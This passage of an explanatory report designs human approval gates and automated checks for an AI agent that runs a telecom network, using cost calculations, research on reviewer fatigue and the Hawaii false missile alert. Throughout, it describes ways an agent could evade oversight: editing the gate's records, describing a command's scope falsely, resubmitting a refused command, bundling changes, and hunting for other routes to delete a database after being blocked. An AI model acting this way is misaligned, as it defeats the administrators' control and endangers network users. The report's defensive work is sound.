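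Suppose, for example, that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 gets 25 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and refuses all 20. The operator then lowers the threshold, which adds 40 requests, only four of them dangerous. Under Turan's formula, average reliability over the 65 requests is 75%. If the 24 dangerous requests are spread evenly among the 65, the reviewer refuses about 18 of them, two fewer than before the threshold was lowered.

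The assumed fatigue curve produces this result, as Turan says. If reviewers stayed equally reliable, reviewing more requests could never let more dangerous ones through. Turan's curve is steep, falling 80 percentage points over 40 requests. In an older study of people reading mammograms, the detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. With that slower decline, adding the 40 requests in the smaller example would raise the number of dangerous requests refused from about 15 to 18. That calculation leaves out any effect of dangerous requests becoming rarer, which could lower that number.

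The results don't support always limiting requests to the reviewer's capacity, either. A reviewer with a capacity of 10 did best when sent 64% of the actions, or 80 requests. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so even an exhausted reviewer who stopped one in five was better than no reviewer. On the example network, perhaps one command in 1,000 is harmful, so most extra requests would waste the administrators' attention. The safest share to review there is probably far below 64%.

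### Adjusting to fatigue and skill

If a reviewer's reliability changes through a shift, a threshold that changes with it might work better. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a system called FALCON that decides whether a person or an AI model should classify each image in a series. It bases each decision on the image and on how many images the person has already classified. The simulated people improve a little as they warm up, then get worse along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many images right as possible while keeping the person's workload between a lower and an upper limit.

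FALCON beat four earlier methods on all four sets of images, measured by accuracy (0 to 100) averaged over different ways of dividing the work between person and model. On the set with the most categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best earlier method 71.0. On the other three, it led by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. When each method trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 5 points with people who tired quickly and by less than 1 point with people who hardly tired. An operator whose administrators stay alert through 30 requests would therefore gain little from FALCON's added complexity.

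The simulation also assumes that every image tires the person equally, whereas a change to 40 zones takes far more effort to read than a restart. It assumes that people recover only between sessions, so it can't show whether a break after 15 requests would help. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with the decline measured in the mammogram study, and it still outperformed the others, but that test used simulated people too.

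The more serious problem with copying FALCON arises when the person is tired. FALCON then gives the image to an AI model that is often right. If an approval gate raises its threshold to send a tired administrator fewer commands, the commands it no longer sends run without approval. A safer gate would keep its threshold and delay commands, narrow their scope or pass them to a fresh administrator.

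*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, an earlier system that accounts for differences between reviewers. DeCCaF distributes suspicious bank account applications among an AI model and a team of fraud analysts. It predicts how likely each analyst is to judge an application correctly, then chooses the assignments that minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The operator can change those capacities between batches, for instance when someone is on leave.

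In tests with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the main competing method in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. Unlike FALCON, it assumes that an analyst's reliability stays the same throughout the day.

The example operator has only two administrators, so it hardly needs an optimisation program to tell which one knows routing better. But it could still measure a separate catch rate for each person and type of command. If one administrator catches 80% of faulty routing changes and the other 40%, the break-even threshold for those changes is $50 when the first reviews them and $100 when the second does. Alves and colleagues warn that analysts who get the hardest cases may look worse than others, and suggest giving everyone some cases at random to make the comparison fair.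 Random cases would also give the weaker administrator some practice with routing changes.

### Limits on how often an agent can escalate

Another approach is to limit how often an agent can escalate decisions to the person responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of a system of machine-readable legal documents that software checks before an agent acts. One of these documents sets the limit. If the agent sends that person too many requests, the software narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver.

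The limit also covers groups of agents. Blycha and colleagues set one rate for the whole group because an agent that can create others could otherwise multiply the requests by copying itself. If the group exceeds that rate, the software narrows the group's permissions or stops it from creating more agents until the responsible person has caught up. An agent cannot approve requests from agents it created.

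Narrowing permissions is a sensible response to overload because it reduces risky commands as well as requests. Requiring a second approver could easily make the overload worse. If two administrators are already struggling to review 100 requests between them, making each read all 100 doubles their work. The proposal is also untested, though Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to find out how well its safeguards work together.

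Someone can also overload reviewers deliberately, so an operator should decide in advance what happens when the limit is reached.

A limit on requests must not let an agent skip approval. If an agent could run its 61st risky command without approval because it had already made 60 requests, the limit would do more harm than the overload. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) avoids this problem in agents that serve individual users. It gives an agent a fixed budget of optional questions, such as requests for clarification, and refuses any beyond that. Confirmations that a policy requires before a consequential action do not count towards the budget, and the agent must still ask for them. The example operator could likewise allow the agent a few optional questions a day and always require approval for commands above the threshold. If there were too many of those commands, the agent would have to stop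 proposing them.

### Several thresholds

A single threshold gives the gate only two responses, to run a command or hold it. Adding a few more lets the operator match the response to the risk. The example operator could use five tiers:

| Tier | Risk score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Below $20 | Restart an access point ($0.01) |
| Run with notice | $20 to $50 | Add a firewall rule in one zone ($25) |
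| One approver | $50 to $1,000 | Change the routing policy in one zone ($200) |
| Two approvers | $1,000 to $5,750 | Change the routing policy in ten zones ($2,000) |
| Refuse | $5,750 and above | Change the routing policy in all 40 zones ($8,000) |

Each boundary comes from a version of the break-even rule. A notice tells an administrator that a command is running, so that they can respond quickly if something goes wrong. Suppose reading a notice costs $5 and the faster response saves 25% of the loss. A notice is then worth sending when the expected loss is above $5/0.25, or $20. An administrator who gets hundreds of notices a day will ignore them, so this tier has to stay small.

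Requiring one approver is worth the cost when a command's risk score is above $50, assuming the approver catches 80% of bad commands. If more commands exceed that score than the administrators can read, the gate should slow the agent down or narrow the scope of its commands before the operator considers raising the threshold.

A second approver adds value by catching harmful commands that the first one misses. If the first misses 20% of harmful commands and the second catches 80% of those, the second review prevents 16% of the original expected loss and is worth its cost when that loss exceeds $250. But the second administrator has the same information and much the same training, so they may well miss the same faults. If they catch only 20% of what the first missed, the second review prevents 4% of the loss and is worth its cost only when the original expected loss exceeds $1,000. The table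 uses this more cautious figure. Two people who each caught only 13.6% of harmful commands would together stop about 25% even if their mistakes were independent, so adding approvers does not make up for poor reviews.

The boundary for refusal depends on the cost of going without the command. With two approvers, the expected cost is $80 for the reviews plus the 16% of the expected loss that both would miss. If going without the command costs $1,000, refusal is cheaper when:

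$80 + 0.16 × risk score > $1,000

This gives a boundary of $5,750. After a refusal at this tier, the agent can still propose a narrower version, such as the same policy in one zone. An administrator also needs a way to reinstate a command when going without it would cost far more than $1,000, for instance because congestion is about to cut off a hospital. Administrators should not be able to reinstate commands on the never list.

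Commands on the always-held list start at one approver, and a high score can move them up to two approvers or to refusal.

A command with two approvers uses two of the day's 60 reviews. If five commands from the always-held list need a second approver each day, the fixed rules take up 20 reviews instead of 15, leaving 40 for everything else. The operator has to count these extra reviews when it sets the boundary for one approver, or approvers will have to rush their reviews of other commands.

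## What happens while a command waits

A command may wait at the approval gate for a few seconds or for hours. In that time, the agent may revise it, the network may change, or the administrator may fail to answer. The gate therefore has to track each command through a fixed set of states:

| State | Meaning | Possible next state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has sent the command and the gate is scoring it | Held, refused or executed |
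| Held | The command is waiting for an administrator | Approved, refused or expired |
| Approved | The required administrators have accepted it, but it has not run | Executed or expired |
| Refused | A rule or an administrator has rejected it | Held, if the gate refused it for its high score and an administrator reinstates it; otherwise none |
| Expired | Time ran out, or the command or the network changed | None |
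| Executed | The gate has sent it to the routers | None |

To retry a refused or expired change, an agent has to propose a new command, which the gate scores from the beginning. The gate should show the administrator any earlier refusal of a similar command. If administrators refuse a harmful command 80% of the time and judge each submission independently, an agent that submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval.

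A command marked "executed" may still have failed. A connection could fail after 25 of 40 zones have accepted a new routing policy, so the gate needs to record which zones changed.

### Keeping the gate outside the agent

If the agent could edit the gate's records, it could change "held" to "approved" and run the command. AWS describes a way to prevent this, in which the workflow pauses and sends a token (a code that identifies the waiting request) to a separate approval application. The administrator decides in that application, which holds the credentials needed to release the command. The agent should never have the token or the credentials.

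The gate also has to verify who is approving. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, accepts the approver's name as text sent with the decision. An operator that copied this code would need to add a login check. Otherwise, anyone who could reach the approval function could approve commands under an administrator's name.

The approval screen, like the risk score, should not rely on the agent's description of the command. An agent might describe a change as "relieve congestion in zone 17" when the command's target field lists all 40 zones.

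### Approving one exact command

In the opinion column *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address, so the purchase no longer matches what the employee approved. Tsipursky argues that any material change should void the approval.

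A gate can ensure that an approval applies only to the exact command it displayed. It calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character of the command changes, when it displays the command and again just before running it. If the two fingerprints differ, the approval lapses.

The network can change while a command waits, and the fingerprint will not show this. For example, an administrator may approve moving traffic onto a spare link that fails five minutes later. The gate should therefore repeat the dry run and recalculate the score just before execution, and cancel the approval if the results differ materially from those the administrator saw.

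The gate should void an approval only when something the command depends on has changed, such as the settings it will overwrite or the links it will load. The example agent issues 2,000 commands a day, or one every 43 seconds, so if any change on the network voided an approval, almost no approval for all 40 zones would stay valid long enough to use.

Operators need one time limit for the administrator's decision and another for running the command after approval. Cloudflare's tools can keep a request waiting for months or years, which may suit an expense claim, but on the example network about 28 other commands will run during a 20-minute wait. Operators might reasonably start by allowing 20 minutes for the decision and five minutes to run the command, with each approval valid for one use.

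### The approval screen

The 40-zone routing policy scores $8,000, so under the five tiers the gate refuses it unless an administrator reinstates it. Suppose congestion is getting worse and going without the policy would cost $5,000. Review by two approvers has an expected cost of only $1,360, including the harm both might miss, so an administrator reinstates the command. Each approver could then see this:

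| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Reach | 200,000 users in 40 zones (the whole network) |
| Current setting | All traffic uses the main links |
| Proposed setting | When a main link is over 80% full, 30% of its traffic moves to the spare link |
| Dry run | Changes one setting on 400 routers; three routers in zone 31 did not respond |
| Reason for the score | 0.5% chance of failure × 200,000 users × $2 an hour × 4 hours = $8,000; loss if it fails, $1.6 million |
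| Way back | Restore the saved settings remotely; if routers lose their connection, engineers must visit them, which takes about four hours |
| Not known | The state of the three routers in zone 31; how the spare links perform at the evening peak |
| If refused | Congestion continues, at an estimated cost of $5,000 |
| Time limit | Decide by 10:20 |

The gate can fill in most of these rows automatically. The unknowns are harder to fill in, because software can list routers that failed to respond but not dangers that nobody has considered. In this example, the three routers that didn't respond are a good reason to refuse the command until an engineer has checked them.

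AWS recommends highlighting the main facts on the screen and storing the full record, including the agent's reasoning and data sources, where the reviewer can open it. Tsipursky would also give the approver a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. For this command, another useful choice would be "run in one zone only", which sends a narrower command back through the gate.

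The approval button should name the action, for instance "Change routing for 200,000 users", because people can click "OK" without noticing what they are approving.

### Whether explanations help

An agent's explanation could help an administrator notice a mistaken assumption, or it could just make the command sound reasonable. AWS calls it a common mistake to show reviewers the action without the agent's reasoning, but it gives no measurements of whether reviewers refuse more harmful commands when they have the reasoning. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages, which is a reason for caution, although people may respond differently from software.

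An operator could test whether explanations help administrators judge commands by comparing decisions made with and without them. Suppose administrators refuse 75% of harmful commands and 10% of safe ones when they can't see the agent's reasons, and 60% and 4% when they can. Their sensitivity, d′, is about 2.0 either way, so they are no better at telling harmful commands from safe ones. But their criterion rises from 0.30 to 0.75, so they need more evidence before refusing a command, and the explanations have only raised trust. If explanations worked, administrators would refuse more harmful commands without refusing many more safe ones.

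Until an operator has such results, it should favour explanations that an administrator can check. An administrator can compare "Zone 17's main link is 94% full" with a live reading from the link shown beside it, but has no way to verify "this change is low-risk".

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, one employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the entire state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency's software had the equivalent of an approval gate with a single approver, though the alert came from a person rather than an AI system.

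The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the false alert. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), an FCC attorney describes how a supervisor began an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m. by playing a recorded message over the phone. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill".

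The officer at the alert terminal chose the live missile alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts and did not repeat the selected message. The officer clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07 to a state with 1.4 million residents and, on an average day, 200,000 visitors.

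The officer later said in a written statement that they had heard "this is not a drill" and believed the threat was real. If so, a clearer prompt would not have helped, because the officer meant to send a live alert. If the officer had instead picked the wrong menu item, a clearer prompt might well have prevented the mistake. Wiley could not tell which account was right because the officer refused to speak to the FCC.

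After Hawaii's false missile alert, the state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), recommended in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that the prompt name the action and that the system require a supervisor's password. According to McGinnis (2018), then a deputy bureau chief at the FCC, in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because everyone else on duty knew it was a drill. He recommended that more than one authorised person check any alert that would reach a large share of the population.

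Some but not all shifts at the agency already required two people. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a review for the governor, also found that the software had no feature to enforce a two-person rule. An approval gate should block a command until two different people have logged in and approved it, whatever the staff's habits are.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

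The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which only stopped the system from sending it to more phones and broadcasters. People who had already received it heard nothing more through the alert system until 8:45.

Some of the delay came from confusion about permission. Before sending a correction, the agency called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert system. Oliveira says the state agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA. But staff told the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security that they knew they didn't need permission and wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious (DHS OIG, *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, 2018).

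The calls took about four minutes, from a first attempt at 8:26 to an answer at 8:30. Writing and sending the correction took about another 14 minutes because the agency had no template for one. The agency has since prepared a template. It also announced a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018).

Before anyone approves a command that affects many users or zones, an operator should prepare a way to reverse it. Approval should cover both the command and its reversal, so that if a new routing policy cuts off users, an engineer can restore the old settings without waiting for a second approval.

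### Whether second checkers catch errors

A second approver could have stopped Hawaii's alert because the other officers had understood the recording correctly. A second approver helps less when both approvers work from the same faulty information, such as an incomplete dry run.

Second checkers may also put in less effort because someone has already looked. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using simulated mammograms in which people searched for a letter E. In one experiment with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector but were actually placed by a script. The script was correct for the first three-quarters of the images, then missed all nine letters in the last quarter.

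Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone could have been due to chance. Of the last nine letters, pairs found 6.1 on average, compared with 3.2 for people working alone, but pairs also made more false alarms. These pairs were probably more independent than most, because the second inspector never saw the first one's real marks.

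Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had mixed results. In two experiments on aircraft autopilots, crews of two detected no more failures than people working alone. In a study of document checking, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

Hospital staff can follow a two-person rule without the second person checking independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but it puts the fully independent share at about 1%. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, and these checks had no significant benefit. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards,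 describes the second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

An approval gate can make checks more independent by hiding the first administrator's decision until the second has recorded theirs. It could also give the second administrator different evidence, such as a dry run from another tool. A refusal by either person should stop the command, although this rule also blocks more safe commands. If each administrator independently refuses 5% of safe commands, the pair will block almost 10%.

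### Who should approve

An approver has to understand the system that the command changes. For the 40-zone routing policy, the operator could choose one administrator who knows routing and another who runs services that depend on it, such as emergency calls. Neither should be the person who gave the agent its task or report to a manager who judges them on how quickly the congestion clears.

Hawaii's agency failed to make sure its staff were ready for the job. Oliveira reports that colleagues had been concerned about the officer for more than ten years and were uncomfortable having the officer on a two-person team. The alert software was only about a month old, and staff had received only basic training on it. Amazon's reported sign-off rule is based on seniority, which would not guarantee the right knowledge either.

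Research on software changes gives another reason to choose approvers who are close to the work. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys organisations about how they build and release software. Its *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It recommended review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

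The survey can't show that formal approval caused poor performance. Organisations with frequent outages may respond by adding approvals, and respondents were reporting on their own employers. The survey also covered software that people wrote, and the review rules often treated many changes alike. A gate that holds 3% of an AI agent's commands because they would affect many users or zones might perform very differently.

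DORA's data supported the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which makes failures more likely. A slow gate could have the same effect on an agent, which could bundle ten small routing changes into one command to avoid ten waits. The gate would catch some of these bundles because they have higher scores, but the operator would also want to make small changes quick to approve. DORA respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

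### When nobody answers

The system should never treat a lack of response as approval. Otherwise a harmful command could run because the administrator was asleep or an attacker had flooded the queue. AWS advises sending a request that times out to another reviewer or falling back to a safe action, usually blocking the command.

Automatic refusal works well for the 40-zone routing policy if the old routes still carry traffic, even slowly. Escalation, which passes the request to someone else, is better when a delay would do serious harm. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24, which would be far too slow for most network faults.

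Some faults spread so quickly that even a short wait does serious harm. Suppose routers in zone 9 start sending out false routes, and the agent proposes isolating the zone. The agent is right about such faults 90% of the time. If it is right, zone 9's users have already lost service, and another zone fails every five minutes. Each failure costs $10,000, so each minute of delay costs $2,000. If the agent is wrong, isolation unnecessarily cuts off 5,000 users, which costs $167 a minute.

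An hour of isolation would have an expected loss of 10% × $10,000, or $1,000, so the gate would normally hold the command for two approvers. Suppose neither answers. The operator's choices compare as follows:

| Response | When someone decides | Expected cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse automatically; engineers later find the fault themselves | After 30 minutes | $54,000 |
| Keep holding the command and escalate | After 7 minutes | $12,600 |
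| Isolate the zone temporarily and escalate | After 7 minutes | $117 |

Temporary isolation does less expected harm as long as the agent is right more than about 8% of the time. But that calculation leaves out danger to life. If the agent is wrong, isolation could stop someone in zone 9 from calling an ambulance. The other zones could instead ignore new routes from zone 9 and keep using the last good ones, which may avoid this danger. If that does not work in every case, the operator has to decide beforehand whether the agent may isolate a zone at all.

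Engineers should test the temporary action in advance and make sure they can still reach the isolated routers. The operator should limit the agent to one such action at a time. Otherwise, an attacker who could fake the signs of a fault might trick the agent into isolating the network zone by zone.

The temporary action needs a time limit too, but reconnecting zone 9 automatically after 15 minutes could let the fault spread again. If nobody has answered by then, the gate should call more people and reconnect the zone only if the false routes have stopped.

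### Emergency access

Sometimes an administrator has to act when the gate has failed or no second approver is available. Emergency access, which engineers often call "break-glass" access, lets a named person make a change without the usual approval. The agent should never have this access, because it could mistake an ordinary problem for an emergency, or an attacker could persuade it that there was one.

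On the example network, emergency access might last an hour and cover only the zones that need it. Opening it should alert the other administrator and start a log that the person with access cannot edit. If the gate is down, the agent's commands should wait while people repair it.

Emergency access also has to work during the emergency. In Hawaii, so many people called the agency that some could not get through. The governor said he could not share the correction on Twitter sooner because he did not know his password. If a telephone company's own network fails, requests for help might not reach its administrators. They need a way to reach each other and the routers that does not depend on the network they are repairing, and they should practise using it.

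Someone who was not involved should review each use of emergency access by the next working day. The reviewer should compare the log with the stated reason, confirm that the emergency permissions have ended, and check whether any temporary changes are still in place. They should ask whether the approval gate could have handled the case. If administrators use emergency access every week, they may be working around a gate that is too slow.

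## Automatic checks and zone-by-zone rollout

When software can make a command safe, administrators can use one more of their 60 daily reviews on a command that software can't make safe. On the example network, a held command no longer needs human approval if automatic controls bring its expected loss below the $50 break-even threshold. This is realistic for some commands that affect one zone, but much harder for a change to all 40 zones.

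### Narrower permissions

An agent clearing congestion in zone 17 doesn't need access to routers in the other 39 zones. The operator could give it a login that works only on zone 17's routers and expires after an hour. If the agent then sent its change to all 40 zones by mistake, the routers in the other 39 would reject it without human review.

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes how Amazon layers such limits. Fixed rules ban destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower rules for each task. The article draws on The Register's interview with Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security. Brandwine describes agents that keep trying one destructive approach, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. If such an agent lacks permission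 to delete the database, it looks for another way to delete it. Amazon got much better results by telling the agent why it could not proceed, for instance because the action would disrupt a live service. An approval gate could also give a reason when it refuses a command, but the limit has to hold even if the agent ignores the reason.

Permissions can't stop a bad change that the agent is allowed to make. The routing policy for zone 17 still has a 0.5% chance of failing, however limited the agent's access is.

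### Fixed policy checks

A policy check compares a command with written rules and always gives the same result for the same command. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* advises customers to start with such checks and run them outside the agent, because attackers can override instructions given to a language model. AWS's own product can inspect individual settings within a command. The example operator might require every command to leave each zone with at least one working link, and reject any command with a required field left blank. The second rule would probably have stopped the policy change that set off Google's outage in June 2025.

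In December 2026 AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical proof methods known as automated reasoning to keep agents within set rules. Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice-president for agentic AI, says in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that it offers "mathematical certainty". That certainty can only cover whether the agent obeys the rules, which may themselves be wrong or rely on an out-of-date inventory.

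### Trial runs

Both controls can fail when the text of a command doesn't show what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine instruction to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The instruction deletes only temporary files in one project but also deletes the source code in another, where it runs a different script.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command, and gives a separate language model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

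Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 72% of tasks with no checks, 63% with Claude Code's auto mode and 8% with Caper. Caper also wrongly blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. When the language model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 4%, but it blocked 62% of the safe tasks. These results need some caution because the team designed both Caper and the tasks. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own, so the 63% does not measure Anthropic's product as sold.

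The example operator would need a copy of its network to do something similar. A small copy could show that a command crashes routers, but probably not that it overloads a link at the evening peak, because the copy wouldn't carry real traffic. A snapshot also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated workspace. Wu and colleagues still recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

### One zone first

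A staged rollout tests a change on part of the live network before applying it to the rest. For example, the gate could split the 40-zone routing policy into two steps. The agent changes zone 17 first, and monitoring software compares that zone's traffic with traffic in similar zones. The other 39 zones receive the policy only if the software finds no fault.

Assume that a faulty policy would fail in every zone, and that monitoring catches 90% of faults before the other zones follow. The expected loss then has two parts:

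first zone: 0.005 × $40,000 = $200

other 39 zones: 0.005 × 0.10 × 39 × $40,000 = $780

The total is $980, compared with $8,000 if the agent changes every zone at once. Review by an administrator who catches 80% of harmful commands would only reduce the $8,000 to $1,640, including the cost of the review.

But $980 is still far above $50. Under the five tiers, with staging, the policy needs a single approver instead of being refused automatically. Even perfect monitoring wouldn't remove the need for that approver, because it would leave the $200 risk in zone 17.

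The best time for the review depends on what the administrator can detect. One who catches 80% of faults by reading the plan should review it before zone 17 changes, which reduces the expected cost to $236. Suppose another administrator catches only 13.6% of faults by reading the plan but, with measurements from a live zone, can catch half of the faults that monitoring misses. The expected cost would then be $887 with a review beforehand and $630 with a review between the two steps.

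Staging can bring a smaller command below the threshold. The routing policy for zone 17 alone has an expected loss of $200. If the agent first applies it to routers that serve 250 of the zone's 5,000 users, and monitoring again catches 90% of faults, the expected loss is $10 for that group and $19 for the other 4,750. The total is $29, so the command can run with a notice to an administrator.

Adding steps to the rollout helps only if the later steps catch faults that the earlier ones missed. For example, the agent could change zone 17, then four more zones, then the last 35. If monitoring catches 90% of the remaining faults at the second step, the expected loss falls to $350. If it misses the same faults, the expected loss is still $980. For the second step, the operator should therefore pick zones with different equipment or heavier traffic than zone 17.

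### When the calculation fails

The $980 depends on faults appearing early, staying in zone 17 and being repairable. The table shows what happens to the expected loss if some of them appear late or spread:

| Assumption | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches 90% of faults in time | $200 | $780 | $980 |
| A tenth of faults spread from zone 17 to every zone at once | $980 | $702 | $1,682 |
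| A third of faults appear too late for monitoring to catch | $200 | $3,120 | $3,320 |
| Every fault appears too late | $200 | $7,800 | $8,000 |

Google's report on its June 2025 outage describes something close to the last row. Engineers had released the new quota code region by region, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty part. Two weeks later, a policy change triggered it. The database had copied that change to every region within seconds, without a staged rollout.

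The example routing policy could fail in the same way because it moves traffic only when a main link is more than 80% full. If zone 17's links stay at 60% during the trial, the policy never takes effect and the trial tests almost nothing. Engineers could briefly lower the trigger in zone 17 to make the policy act, or wait until after the evening peak. If waiting raises the share of faults caught in time from 60% to 90%, it reduces the expected loss by $2,340, which is worthwhile if the extra hours of congestion cost less than that.

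Shared dependencies cause two problems. If zone 17 loads its routing policy from a file that every zone reads, the first step changes all 40 zones and there is no trial. The second problem is a fault that appears only at scale. A spare link might carry the extra traffic from one zone but fail when several zones that share it all switch over. A single-zone trial can't reveal this, so the operator has to work out the combined load beforehand.

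A staged rollout can also lead engineers to make a second change everywhere at once, as when Cloudflare's engineers switched off their testing tool on every server. An approval gate should put a fix through the same stages as the change that made it necessary.

The calculation does not hold for irreversible changes, because stopping the rollout at zone 17 does not undo the damage there. Staging the firmware update described earlier may save the devices in the other 39 zones, but the $50 of expected damage in the first zone remains. Staging may not help at all with a leak of customer data, because one leaked file could contain every customer's details.

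Wu and colleagues also tested a system that lets a command run, shows the agent what changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 21.2% with this system and 19.7% with no checks. They attribute the increase to the agent sending passwords and similar secrets, which it could not take back, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Automatic rollback

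Automatic rollback restores the old settings when monitoring detects a fault, without waiting for an engineer. A bad routing policy can take four hours to repair. To avoid this, each router could restore the old policy unless it receives a confirmation within ten minutes of accepting the new one.

A ten-minute outage in one zone costs about $1,700 instead of $40,000. If the timer restores service after 90% of faults and engineers repair the rest by hand, the expected loss in zone 17 falls from $200 to about $28. But the $780 for the other zones does not change, because it comes from faults that monitoring misses, and in those cases the software would send the confirmation.

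Monitoring can also reverse safe changes. If it reverses 5% of them, and going without a change costs $1,000, the mistaken rollbacks cost about $50 per change, which is more than a review costs. Engineers can reduce these mistakes by making the monitoring less sensitive, but then it will miss more real faults.

The old settings may no longer fit the network if other commands already depend on the new ones. This could happen within minutes on the example network. While the new policy is being tested in zone 17, the gate should hold any other command that depends on it.

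### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The controls so far need either a written rule or a measurable fault, but a classifier can judge commands that no rule covers. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. In Anthropic's test, that classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

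In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. More than 20 default rules cover what to block, such as deploying code to a live service or changing shared resources that the agent did not create. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier flagged commands that would have stopped processes across about 2,000 groups of software containers and destroyed AI training runs in progress.

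When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the process ends, according to Anthropic's engineering account. Ending the process would suit the example network better than returning to manual approval, because an agent that has proposed 20 dangerous commands may well be faulty or under attack, and an administrator should find out why before reviewing any more.

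Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

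If a classifier performed equally well on network commands, 2,000 harmless commands a day would produce about 170 false alarms with the first stage alone and eight with both. The operator could use both stages for ordinary commands and only the cautious first stage for the dozen or so that exceed the reach cap. This would add about one false alarm a day among those commands, which is acceptable if the classifier misses fewer harmful ones.

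### The evidence from real sessions

Anthropic reported serious harm that users had not asked for in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones, but this was not a randomised comparison. Some users switch to manual approval when the stakes are high. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them.

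Anthropic's use of flagged sessions, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, could also distort the comparison. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include 63 with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic's post doesn't indicate that this happened, but readers can't rule it out because the post omits the number of sessions in each group. A fair test would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of sessions from each.

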